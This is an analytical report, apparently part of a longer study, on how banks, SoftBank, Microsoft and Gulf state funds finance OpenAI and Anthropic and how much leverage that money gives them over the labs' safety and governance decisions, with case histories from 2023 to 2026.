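SoftBank first sold or pledged what it already owned. In the last quarter of 2025, according to the finance magazine IFR, it raised $10.1 billion by selling shares in Nvidia and two telephone companies. It borrowed another $9.1 billion through margin loans, which are backed by shares and let the lender demand more security if the share price falls. These loans were backed by shares in Arm, the British chip designer SoftBank controls, and in SoftBank's Japanese mobile business.

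SoftBank needed a larger loan for its $30 billion investment in OpenAI in 2026. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists five lenders for a $40 billion facility signed on 27 March: JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui (SMBC) and MUFG. SoftBank didn't disclose how much each bank committed. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing, and this one was due on 25 March 2027. The banks took no collateral, so they were relying on SoftBank as a whole for repayment and had no specific claim on its OpenAI shares.

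SoftBank used the facility for its first two payments to OpenAI and had drawn $30 billion by September. The other $10 billion may have gone to general corporate purposes, which the facility also covered.

SoftBank then replaced the bridge loan well before it was due. In early September it signed a two-year loan of $11.87 billion with about 20 banks, up from a target of $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. On 15 September it repaid the $25.9 billion still outstanding, as SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) had announced. Later that month it sold over $11 billion of junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, calls it the largest corporate junk bond sale ever. The last $10 billion for OpenAI came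 from foreign-currency bonds, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). Earlier in the year, SoftBank had also sold a record amount of bonds to retail investors in Japan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*.

The refinancing reduced any single lender's bargaining power over SoftBank. In the spring SoftBank owed five banks a very large sum, all of it due on the same day. By October it owed money to about 20 banks and many bondholders, who cannot easily negotiate as a group.

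Lenders bargained hardest over a loan to SoftBank secured by its OpenAI shares. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that their doubts about OpenAI's value had cut the planned loan from $10 billion to $6 billion, at an interest rate 4.25 percentage points above the benchmark. SoftBank had paid 1.5 points above the benchmark in 2018, when it borrowed $8 billion against its shares in the Chinese company Alibaba. The Next Web explained that the banks could have sold those shares the morning after a default because they traded in New York. Banks cannot do that with shares in a private company. The Next Web (2026) reported that SoftBank offered a corporate guarantee in July, which would make it responsible for the debt whatever happened to the shares. SoftBank got the full $10 billion in August.

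Singh, in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports that the stated collateral for this loan is the borrower's cash account and that SoftBank has not formally pledged its OpenAI shares, although press reports usually describe them as collateral. A default would therefore not in itself make the banks OpenAI shareholders. But Singh adds that if the shares lose enough value, the borrower may have to add cash or repay the loan. Many of the same lenders had earlier helped to finance the stake, according to Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026).

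| Borrowing in 2026 | Amount | Lenders | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge facility, March | $40 billion available, $30 billion drawn, all repaid by September | JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho, SMBC, MUFG | None |
| Loan tied to OpenAI shares, August | $10 billion | A group of global lenders | Cash account, with more cash due if the shares fall far enough |
| Two-year loan, September | $11.87 billion | About 20 banks | Not disclosed |
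| Junk bonds, September | Over $11 billion | Bond investors | Not disclosed |

The lenders got concessions before they lent the money, as the theory predicts. Every known concession made repayment more likely, and none concerned what OpenAI does.

SoftBank's lenders would struggle to get anything else, because OpenAI isn't a party to these loans. A bank could ask SoftBank to promise to use its rights at OpenAI in a certain way, but those rights don't include appointing a director. SoftBank's chief risk officer writes that his office works with the Vision Fund teams and receives updates on OpenAI's business conditions and operational progress (Ichimura 2026, *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)*). A bank could ask for the same updates, if SoftBank were free to share them.

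### Why the developer borrows and not the lab

OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to rent most of the data centre planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, beside the gas plants that Japan has promised to fund. SB Energy will build, own and operate the site under the 20-year lease, according to Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised SB Energy (*Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI will use 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there.

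OpenAI could in theory borrow the money and build the data centre itself, but banks would then be lending tens of billions of dollars to a company that spends far more than it earns. A developer can offer them better security. It typically sets up a separate company for each site, which takes out the loan and owns the buildings and the right to the rent. If the loan goes bad, the lenders can seize the site without competing with the developer's other creditors. The lab, as tenant, spreads the cost over the length of the lease.

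Banks will not lend until the tenant has signed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* notes that developers need customers to commit before spending billions on a facility. Even then, the lenders have to believe that OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia has agreed to cover part of that risk with a guarantee of up to $105 billion on the site's first 4.25 gigawatts. This is a residual value guarantee, which generally pays out if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia can choose whether to cover the remaining capacity, and if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor.

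That gives Nvidia more leverage over the later stages of the project than any bank has. Nvidia is also the site's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment, so it has a strong reason to want the project finished.

Twelve of the 19 lenders that SB Energy names are foreign. In SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, an application to a federal permitting agency, the company lists:

- MUFG, SMBC and Mizuho from Japan
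- Royal Bank of Canada and CIBC from Canada
- Deutsche Bank, ING, Société Générale, Natixis, Crédit Agricole and Santander from Europe
- Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

They and other lenders have provided over $17 billion for SB Energy and all its projects. The application doesn't break the sum down by bank, project or security. Latitude Media reports from SB Energy's draft prospectus that construction of the Ohio data centre hasn't started and that the company has no data centres in operation, so little of the money can have gone into the Ohio site so far. Customers have still signed data-centre contracts with SB Energy worth $430 billion.

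Foreign banks have lent more at other Stargate sites. In late 2025, JPMorgan and MUFG arranged about $38 billion of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The borrower, the developer Vantage Data Centers, will lease the buildings to Oracle, which will supply the computing power to OpenAI. SMBC, MUFG and the French bank BNP Paribas helped lead a loan of about $18 billion for a similar site in New Mexico.

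The three big Japanese banks therefore lend to SoftBank, to SB Energy, to other developers and, through their government's trade deal, to the gas plants at Portsmouth. If any foreign lenders could slow OpenAI's expansion, these banks could. But they also earn fees from it. Units of all three are among the underwriters of SB Energy's planned $5 billion share sale, along with Royal Bank of Canada, ING, Natixis and Santander, according to Renaissance Capital. A bank that made trouble over a loan would risk losing that business.

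### How a lender gets a say

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre for a lab and takes the money in ten instalments of $1 billion. Before each instalment, an independent engineer has to confirm that the work is on schedule, the permits are valid, the insurance is in place and the lab's lease is still in force. If any of these conditions isn't met, the banks can withhold the money or waive the condition, often in exchange for a fee or better terms.

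The developer also has to report to the lenders, usually every month during construction and every quarter afterwards. It also agrees to covenants, such as promising not to change the lease without the lenders' consent or to keep the rent at or above 1.3 times its loan payments. If the payments are $1 billion a year and the rent drops to $1.2 billion, the developer has broken a covenant even though it can still pay its debts. The lenders can then intervene before it misses a payment.

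If the developer doesn't fix a breach in time, it is in default. The banks can then stop lending, demand all their money back or seize the site. They often have step-in rights, which let them take over the developer's contracts, hire someone else to finish the building and collect the rent. The tenant usually signs an agreement to give the banks time to do this before cancelling the lease.

These rights give lenders detailed control over a building. They can decide whether a second hall goes up before the first is finished, or whether the developer may switch to a cheaper cooling system. They can also delay a lab's computing power by withholding loan funds, which matters a great deal if the lab has planned its next model around that power. But a lender that withholds funds without a contractual reason is itself in breach, and the usual reasons concern the building, the borrower and the rent.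 Lenders would therefore have no grounds to withhold funds because they disliked the model the lab intended to train there.

Step-in rights are even less useful against a lab. Banks that took over the Ohio site would want OpenAI to stay, because evicting it would leave them with an empty 8-gigawatt data centre and no rent.

A lender could get promises directly from a lab by lending to it, and foreign banks have made some such loans. In October 2024, OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line, which lets a company borrow and repay as it likes up to a limit, with nine banks, including SMBC, Santander, UBS and HSBC. Anthropic arranged one for $2.5 billion in May 2025, with MUFG, Barclays and Royal Bank of Canada among the lenders. These sums are too small to give the banks much leverage. A source told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing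 debut*, that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so losing a $4 billion credit line would barely inconvenience it.

### What powerful funders have asked for

No published term of any of these loans or leases makes funding depend on how a lab tests, secures or releases its models. Most of the full contracts are private, so such terms could still exist. The contracts that Anthropic filed are better evidence, because they show what funders with bargaining power chose to ask for.

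The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent for chips. According to Rijo, a note normally carries 9% interest a year, but 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash. Instead, it is added to the debt every quarter, so after five years a $1 billion note would have grown to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The higher rate thus penalizes Anthropic automatically, without Broadcom having to go to court or cut off the chips.

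Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. This condition could work against safety. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for three months and therefore missed a target, it might lose access to part of the money just when its income was lower. Nothing suggests that Google intended this, and any revenue target would have the same effect.

Revenue and chip deliveries are useful contract terms because both sides can count them. A covenant requiring a lab's models to be "safe" would invite constant disputes. A lender could require something observable, such as an outside auditor's report before each release, but neither Broadcom nor Google is known to have asked for that. Both companies are American and supply things that Anthropic can't easily get elsewhere. No foreign funder is known to have won any comparable terms.

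### The precedent of the Equator Principles

Banks have previously attached conditions to loans for reasons other than repayment. In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social rules for financing large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Well over a hundred institutions have since joined, including MUFG, Mizuho, SMBC and Canada's largest banks.

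A member bank sorts a project into one of three risk categories. For the riskiest category, the borrower has to assess the likely harm, consult the people affected and write a plan to limit the damage. The loan contract then includes a covenant to follow the plan, and an independent expert checks that the borrower does. The method uses the same tools as any other project loan: conditions the borrower must meet before the bank lends the money, then reports and covenants. It relies on detailed standards from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, so each bank doesn't have to decide what is acceptable.

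The evidence that lenders' requirements change projects is mixed and comes mostly from individual cases. Sakhalin II, an oil and gas project off Russia's Pacific coast, moved an undersea pipeline in 2005 to avoid the feeding grounds of endangered grey whales. The project was still seeking loans from public and commercial banks at the time, and it had commissioned an independent scientific review. Environmental groups were also campaigning hard, so the change can't be attributed to lenders alone.

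By contrast, the banks that objected to the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States had already signed the loan and could only sell their parts of it. Seventeen banks financed the pipeline. Most were members of the Equator Principles, and several were Japanese or Canadian. After the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and its supporters protested in 2016, ING, BNP Paribas and the Norwegian bank DNB sold their parts. Other lenders replaced them, and oil was flowing by June 2017.

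Members publish how many projects they reviewed in each category, but it is hard to tell from these counts what any borrower did differently. Support has also weakened. The four largest American banks, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, left in early 2024.

The principles can already apply to a data-centre loan, where they would cover issues such as water use, air pollution from gas turbines and consultation with neighbours, but not what the computers are used for. Extending them to models would require a ready-made standard that banks could adopt, and probably the agreement of the lab, which isn't the borrower. The Dakota case also suggests that a few cautious banks would achieve little if other lenders are keen to lend.

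### What happens to SoftBank when OpenAI stumbles

An investment gives the investor leverage over the lab only if the investor can use it without seriously harming itself. SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion at the end of September, before its last payment, and $45 billion of that was profit it had booked but not received. Market prices show that SoftBank's fortunes now closely follow OpenAI's.

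In late June, reports that OpenAI would probably delay its stock market listing until 2027 cut SoftBank's market value by about $38 billion in a day. In September, Altman confirmed that OpenAI wouldn't list in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns. That weekend he and Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and on the Monday SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13%.

SoftBank's shares fell by up to 16.58% on 20 November. Not all of the fall was related to OpenAI, since the main Japanese share index lost up to 4.85% the same day and AI stocks were dropping around the world. Still, SoftBank's shares fell more than three times as far as the index.

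The price of insuring SoftBank's debt against default followed a similar pattern. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026) put it at about 355 basis points in March, or $355,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. By early December it was about 585, the highest since 2009, according to BriefTea's *SoftBank credit risk hits highest since 2009 on OpenAI worries*, a summary of a later Bloomberg report.

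Rating agencies have been less consistent. S&P, which rated SoftBank one step below investment grade, lowered its outlook to negative in March because of the $30 billion investment. The Japan Credit Rating Agency titled its opinion "OpenAI's Business Operations to Be Closely Watched". Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* reports that S&P restored the outlook to stable in July, but only because a rise in Arm's share price had reduced SoftBank's debt relative to the value of its assets.

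Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan.

Oracle is exposed in the same way as SoftBank. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade in July and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted business.

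### A worked example

SoftBank measures its financial safety by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its debt minus its cash, divided by the value of everything it owns. It aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times. S&P, which also counts margin loans, estimated the ratio at 33% in March.

Take a simplified SoftBank with $250 billion of holdings, of which $100 billion is OpenAI, and $50 billion of net debt.

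| | Start | OpenAI falls 30% | OpenAI falls 50% | All holdings fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares | $100bn | $70bn | $50bn | $80bn |
| Other holdings | $150bn | $150bn | $150bn | $120bn |
| Total holdings | $250bn | $220bn | $200bn | $200bn |
| Net debt | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| Loan-to-value | 20% | 22.7% | 25% | 25% |

SoftBank would reach its limit if OpenAI alone lost half its value, or if all of SoftBank's holdings fell by 20%. The second is the more realistic danger because Arm, SoftBank's other large holding, also benefits from the AI boom.

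Suppose the OpenAI shares then fell by 60% and everything else held its price. Total holdings would be $190 billion and the ratio 26.3%. The company could bring the ratio back to 25% by selling $3.3 billion of assets and using the money to repay debt. That's manageable if it can find buyers for assets other than its OpenAI shares.

SoftBank set the 25% limit itself, so crossing it wouldn't put the company in default, though it would probably make new borrowing more expensive. But under the August loan, a fall in OpenAI's value can trigger a contractual demand for cash. SoftBank hasn't published the level that triggers it. Its cash had already fallen from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion (about $14 billion) in the quarter to June, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*.

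### Who can afford to walk away

An investor in this position has largely lost the power to influence a company by threatening to withhold money. OpenAI's executives know that if SoftBank announced it would stop investing because the company was being reckless, SoftBank would drive down the price of its own largest asset and might have to find cash for its banks the same week.

SoftBank may even have to invest more in OpenAI to protect its existing stake. OpenAI has been struggling to raise another $20 billion, despite cutting both the amount and the valuation it sought, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites. A share sale at a lower price would force SoftBank to write down the value of its whole stake. It therefore has a reason to join the round and hold the price up, whatever it thinks of OpenAI's conduct.

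But financial trouble at SoftBank could hurt OpenAI, which gives OpenAI reason to help keep it solvent. If SoftBank ran short of cash, it might have to sell OpenAI shares just before OpenAI's listing, which would lower the price for every shareholder. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is also supposed to build three data-centre campuses for OpenAI, and SoftBank couldn't easily help pay for them if it were in trouble. OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the company in January. OpenAI has since received warrants (rights to buy shares) worth $5.5 billion.

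SoftBank and OpenAI depend on each other, but SoftBank's need is more urgent. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so its $130 billion would last almost three years at that rate. It could look for another developer in that time, and SB Energy could still rely on outside lenders and Nvidia's guarantee. SoftBank has no comparable substitute for OpenAI. The delayed listing fits this reading. SoftBank stood to gain a great deal from a listing in 2026, but Altman postponed it, citing safety, and SoftBank still made its last payment on time. SoftBank may have objected in private, but the listing was still delayed.

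OpenAI's interest in keeping SoftBank solvent could still give SoftBank some influence over financial decisions, such as the timing of the listing or the terms of a lease. That influence would be unlikely to favour caution, because an investor with loans to service needs the lab's value to rise soon. If SoftBank's position got worse in 2027, it would most likely ask OpenAI to list earlier.

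## Case histories: when investors pressed a lab and what followed

By late 2026, SoftBank depended too heavily on OpenAI's success to threaten the company. Other investors have had stronger bargaining positions. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had no seats on its board, but they helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman as chief executive.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft described what led to the vote, as the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, had written a report accusing Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment in which AI couldn't be developed safely.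 Safety was therefore part of the dispute, although OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the next day that the company's safety practices weren't the reason for the dismissal.

OpenAI's investors wanted Sam Altman back as CEO but had no formal way to reinstate him. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and the New York firm Thrive Capital was the second-largest shareholder. Both learned of his firing minutes before the public did, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. Fortune (2023) reported that some investors were considering legal action but had few options. Pressure on the board came instead from job offers at Microsoft, a letter from OpenAI's staff and a pending share sale.

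GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that by Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to support Altman. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft then offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. It estimated that hiring the staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. Nadella later testified that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

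By Monday morning, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). Sutskever signed it too. He testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. His testimony is the best evidence of what changed a director's vote, and it suggests that the staff's threat mattered more than anything an investor said to the board.

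But the staff's threat depended partly on Microsoft, which had promised positions for all of them, according to their letter. Without that promise, anyone who resigned would have given up unearned shares worth an average of about $36 million per employee, or $25 billion in total. Many would probably have threatened to leave anyway. Microsoft's technology chief wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. But the offer greatly reduced what employees would lose by leaving, so the board had more reason to believe the threat.

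The share sale gave employees a further reason to want Altman back. A group led by Thrive had offered to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If all the shares had come from employees, they would have received an average of about $1.4 million each. The group had not yet sent the money, and Shontell said the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was going ahead again as soon as Altman returned.

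Whether Thrive used the sale as a threat is less clear. An online profile, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, says that Thrive signalled it would go ahead only if Altman came back, but this is weak evidence. Thrive hardly needed to say so, because nobody would have paid the old price for a company whose staff were leaving. Shontell also heard that a venture capital firm, which she did not name, had helped draft the staff letter. OpenAI's lawyers have since called the claim that employees acted for money "outrageous", and no document can show how far employees signed out of loyalty and how far because of their shares.

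The letter did the most of the three to bring Altman back. Microsoft's offer strengthened the letter considerably, and the share sale probably had a smaller effect.

Microsoft also helped to choose the new board. In messages that GeekWire read after the court unredacted them, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to a former head of Google's cloud business and a former Amazon director because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined. Microsoft's president called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Legally it could have, but it had good reason to listen because the company had just nearly lost its whole staff to Microsoft.

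Microsoft's motives were commercial. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. The outcome still affected safety, since three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. One of them, Tasha McCauley, had been alarmed that OpenAI could launch ChatGPT without telling the board. OpenAI says its governance improved afterwards, citing five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

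The investors known to have taken part were all American, and a foreign investor would struggle to do the same. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's researchers more than a salary because it owned the supercomputers they used and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. SoftBank, which bought its first OpenAI shares ten months later, has neither.

### SoftBank's 2025 deadline

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace its capped-profit structure. Three months later, SoftBank made its first large investment in the company, agreeing to lead a round of up to $40 billion but explicitly making half of it conditional on the change. The terms, published in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), set a deadline of the end of 2025, which could slip to early 2026 in some circumstances.

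| Payment to OpenAI | If it recapitalised in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to its claimants. At OpenAI, profits above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit, and SoftBank wanted uncapped ordinary shares. The published condition did not cover who should control the company.

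That omission became important on 5 May 2025, when OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI had planned to end that control, but reversed its decision after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and pressure from civic leaders and former employees. The following week SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed" and that SoftBank had expected something like this. He repeated the year-end deadline, NBC DFW reported. He also said that other parties might intervene, which SoftBank could not control.

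OpenAI's lawyers cited investors' demands in their argument to California's attorney general. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter dated 15 May, said that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI couldn't offer conventional shares, and that the money it had secured was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers had a reason to emphasise this, since they wanted the attorney general to let the recapitalisation go ahead, but SoftBank's own terms support their account.

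Microsoft could still have blocked the recapitalisation. Its original 2019 agreement gave investors votes on major decisions in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, enough for a veto. A Microsoft executive testified that this covered the recapitalisation. SoftBank's deadline therefore strengthened Microsoft's position, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if Microsoft waited. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of cloud services. It gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. It is impossible to say how much the deadline improved these terms for Microsoft.

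Microsoft and OpenAI signed an outline agreement on 11 September and gave themselves 45 days to finish. According to Muppidi's *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*, SoftBank's board then approved its second payment, of $22.5 billion, provided that the restructuring went through. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October, after both attorneys general said they would not oppose it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). SoftBank paid on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11% (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

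SoftBank's money probably affected the timing more than the structure. OpenAI already wanted to remove the profit caps, and earlier investors had already pushed for it. Reuters reported that investors in the October 2024 round could reclaim their money or renegotiate if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank brought that October 2026 deadline forward by about ten months. The attorneys general prevailed on control, and SoftBank adjusted. Goto's comment may mean SoftBank never cared who appointed the directors, or that it cared but saw no point in objecting.

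SoftBank's demand was commercial, but the deadline it created may have accidentally helped safety. OpenAI needed the attorneys general to agree before the end of the year, and in exchange they obtained the safety conditions that now bind its directors. Without the deadline, OpenAI could have held out for longer.

SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in February 2026 and announced only "customary closing conditions", either because it already had what it wanted or because it could no longer insist on more.

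Microsoft had used its money in much the same way in 2022. Mira Murati, an OpenAI vice-president at the time, testified that Altman described a $100 million revenue target as important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. The next instalment was worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. Like SoftBank, Microsoft asked before it paid, and for something that would raise the value of its stake.

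### SoftBank and the Stargate sites

SoftBank also wanted to build and rent out data centres. It was to develop two of the five Stargate sites announced in September 2025, one in Lordstown, Ohio, and the other in Milam County, Texas. SoftBank had recently bought a car factory in Lordstown, so OpenAI was choosing a place that its investor already controlled.

SoftBank's shares in OpenAI may have had little to do with this apparent influence. Sites with enough land and electricity are scarce, and a lab in a hurry will deal with anyone who has them. Oracle was not a major OpenAI shareholder, yet in July 2025 it agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI, as TechInformed recounts. SoftBank's two sites were to provide 1.5 gigawatts. SoftBank's part grew much larger only in August 2026, when OpenAI leased most of the Portsmouth site, where SoftBank could offer federal land and the prospect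 of Japanese-funded power plants.

Building for OpenAI has also exposed SoftBank to losses. The group lost ¥768 billion (about $4.7 billion) between April and September 2026, largely because of a review of its American data-centre plans, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers*. There is no sign that SoftBank has used its position as landlord to influence which models OpenAI trains or how it tests them.

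### What Japan got from the joint venture

SoftBank has a long history of bringing American internet companies to Japan. Kenneth Siegel, a lawyer on SoftBank's board, worked on several of these ventures, including Yahoo Japan. Siegel (2026) writes in *Message from External Board Director* that Masayoshi Son uses relationships with leading companies as a foundation for new businesses, and that the board sees the OpenAI stake partly in this way. He gives the relationship and the growth of SoftBank's assets as reasons for the investment and doesn't mention safety.

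In February 2025, SoftBank announced that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies (SoftBank Group, 2025). The two would also set up a 50-50 joint venture to sell a customised service, Cristal intelligence, exclusively to major companies in Japan. In return, SoftBank companies would get "priority access in Japan" to OpenAI's most advanced models.

The promise was to SoftBank's companies, including Arm, not to Japan as a whole. The wording suggests that SoftBank would come ahead of other customers in Japan. It doesn't suggest that SoftBank would get a model before American customers, and no such case is publicly known. When the joint venture launched in November 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) didn't mention priority access in its announcement.

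Japan got little local capacity from the deal either. The partners promised only to explore keeping customers' data on servers in Japan. OpenAI started offering business customers data storage in Japan in May 2025, but it did the same in India, Singapore and South Korea at the time, so SoftBank's investment probably doesn't explain this. OpenAI's Tokyo office opened in April 2024, five months before SoftBank first bought OpenAI shares, so it wasn't a result of the investment.

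So far the venture has mostly been a slow-moving sales channel. In February 2026, a year after the first announcement, SoftBank (2026) was still describing early deployments and planning a rollout by the end of the year. That June, SoftBank and OpenAI launched a service to fix software security weaknesses, aimed at the 3,000 leading companies behind Japan's airports, power systems and other infrastructure (Kageyama, 2026, *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks*). The service will benefit the public if it works, but it is a use of OpenAI's technology that did not require OpenAI to change any safety policy.

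OpenAI would probably have wanted a large Japanese distributor even if SoftBank had never invested. OpenAI also gained a customer that had promised to spend billions. A customer of that size can normally threaten to switch to a rival, but SoftBank has weakened that threat. In late 2025, Goto told Nikkei Asia that SoftBank did not intend to back other developers of general-purpose models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SoftBank to Maintain Focus on OpenAI, Report Says*.

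### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic long avoided raising money from Gulf governments. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was still able to buy about $500 million of the shares, though the money went to FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic.

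The policy changed in July 2025. In a memo to staff obtained by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek Gulf investment. He thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

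Amodei wanted investors to get a financial return and nothing else, but he worried that they might still gain soft power. If Anthropic was counting on a fund to join its next funding round, it would find it harder to refuse the fund's requests, such as one for a large data centre in the Gulf. He opposed building large data centres there because they would give authoritarian governments a hold over the supply of computing power. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without promising such things, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

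This is the same bargaining power that SoftBank had before its second payment, except that it comes from the lab's hope of getting more money rather than from a contract.

Two months later Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern state money as a source the company had previously ignored. Qatar's fund invested again in both 2026 rounds, and Abu Dhabi's MGX joined it. The Gulf funds have therefore spent more than a year in the position that worried Amodei.

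No later decision by Anthropic is publicly known to have been a concession to them. This is only weakly reassuring, because soft power would most likely work through things Anthropic chose not to do. If it had drafted a criticism of an American plan to sell chips to the Gulf and decided not to publish it, outsiders would never find out. The risk should be lower after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, because a company that can sell shares to anyone depends less on whether one fund joins the next round.

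The memo is better evidence of influence than anything the investors are known to have done afterwards. Anthropic's reluctance to take Gulf money was a policy about who should gain power from AI, which is close to a safety policy. Anthropic changed that policy because it needed capital. It did so before Qatar's fund had invested, and nothing suggests that the fund had to ask for the change. Competition also played a part, because OpenAI and xAI had already taken Gulf money and Anthropic would have fallen behind by refusing it.

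### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare. The models returned on 1 July. Foreign investors including GIC, Temasek, MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Samsung had a great deal at stake, because they had joined a $65 billion round only weeks before the withdrawal.

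Neither these investors nor their home governments are publicly known to have had advance notice of the order, private access to the models while it was in force, or any part in ending it. Some of this could have happened privately. Anthropic wasn't yet listed, so the fair-disclosure rule would not have stopped it from warning GIC, although it may have had little notice itself. Private access is much less likely, because export controls restrict what foreigners can receive and a foreign state fund would have been one of the hardest customers for Anthropic to keep supplying.

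The episode is only a modest test of foreign investors' influence, because American investors didn't prevent the order either, even though Amazon and Google together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic. It does show that a stake in a lab doesn't guarantee a country access to the lab's models. The US government can interrupt that access without consulting any shareholder.

A government has a better claim to early access to a lab's models if it can offer something the lab needs. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has examined some of Anthropic's models before their release. It got that access through its technical expertise and an agreement with the company, not through the shares held by the British investment firm Baillie Gifford.

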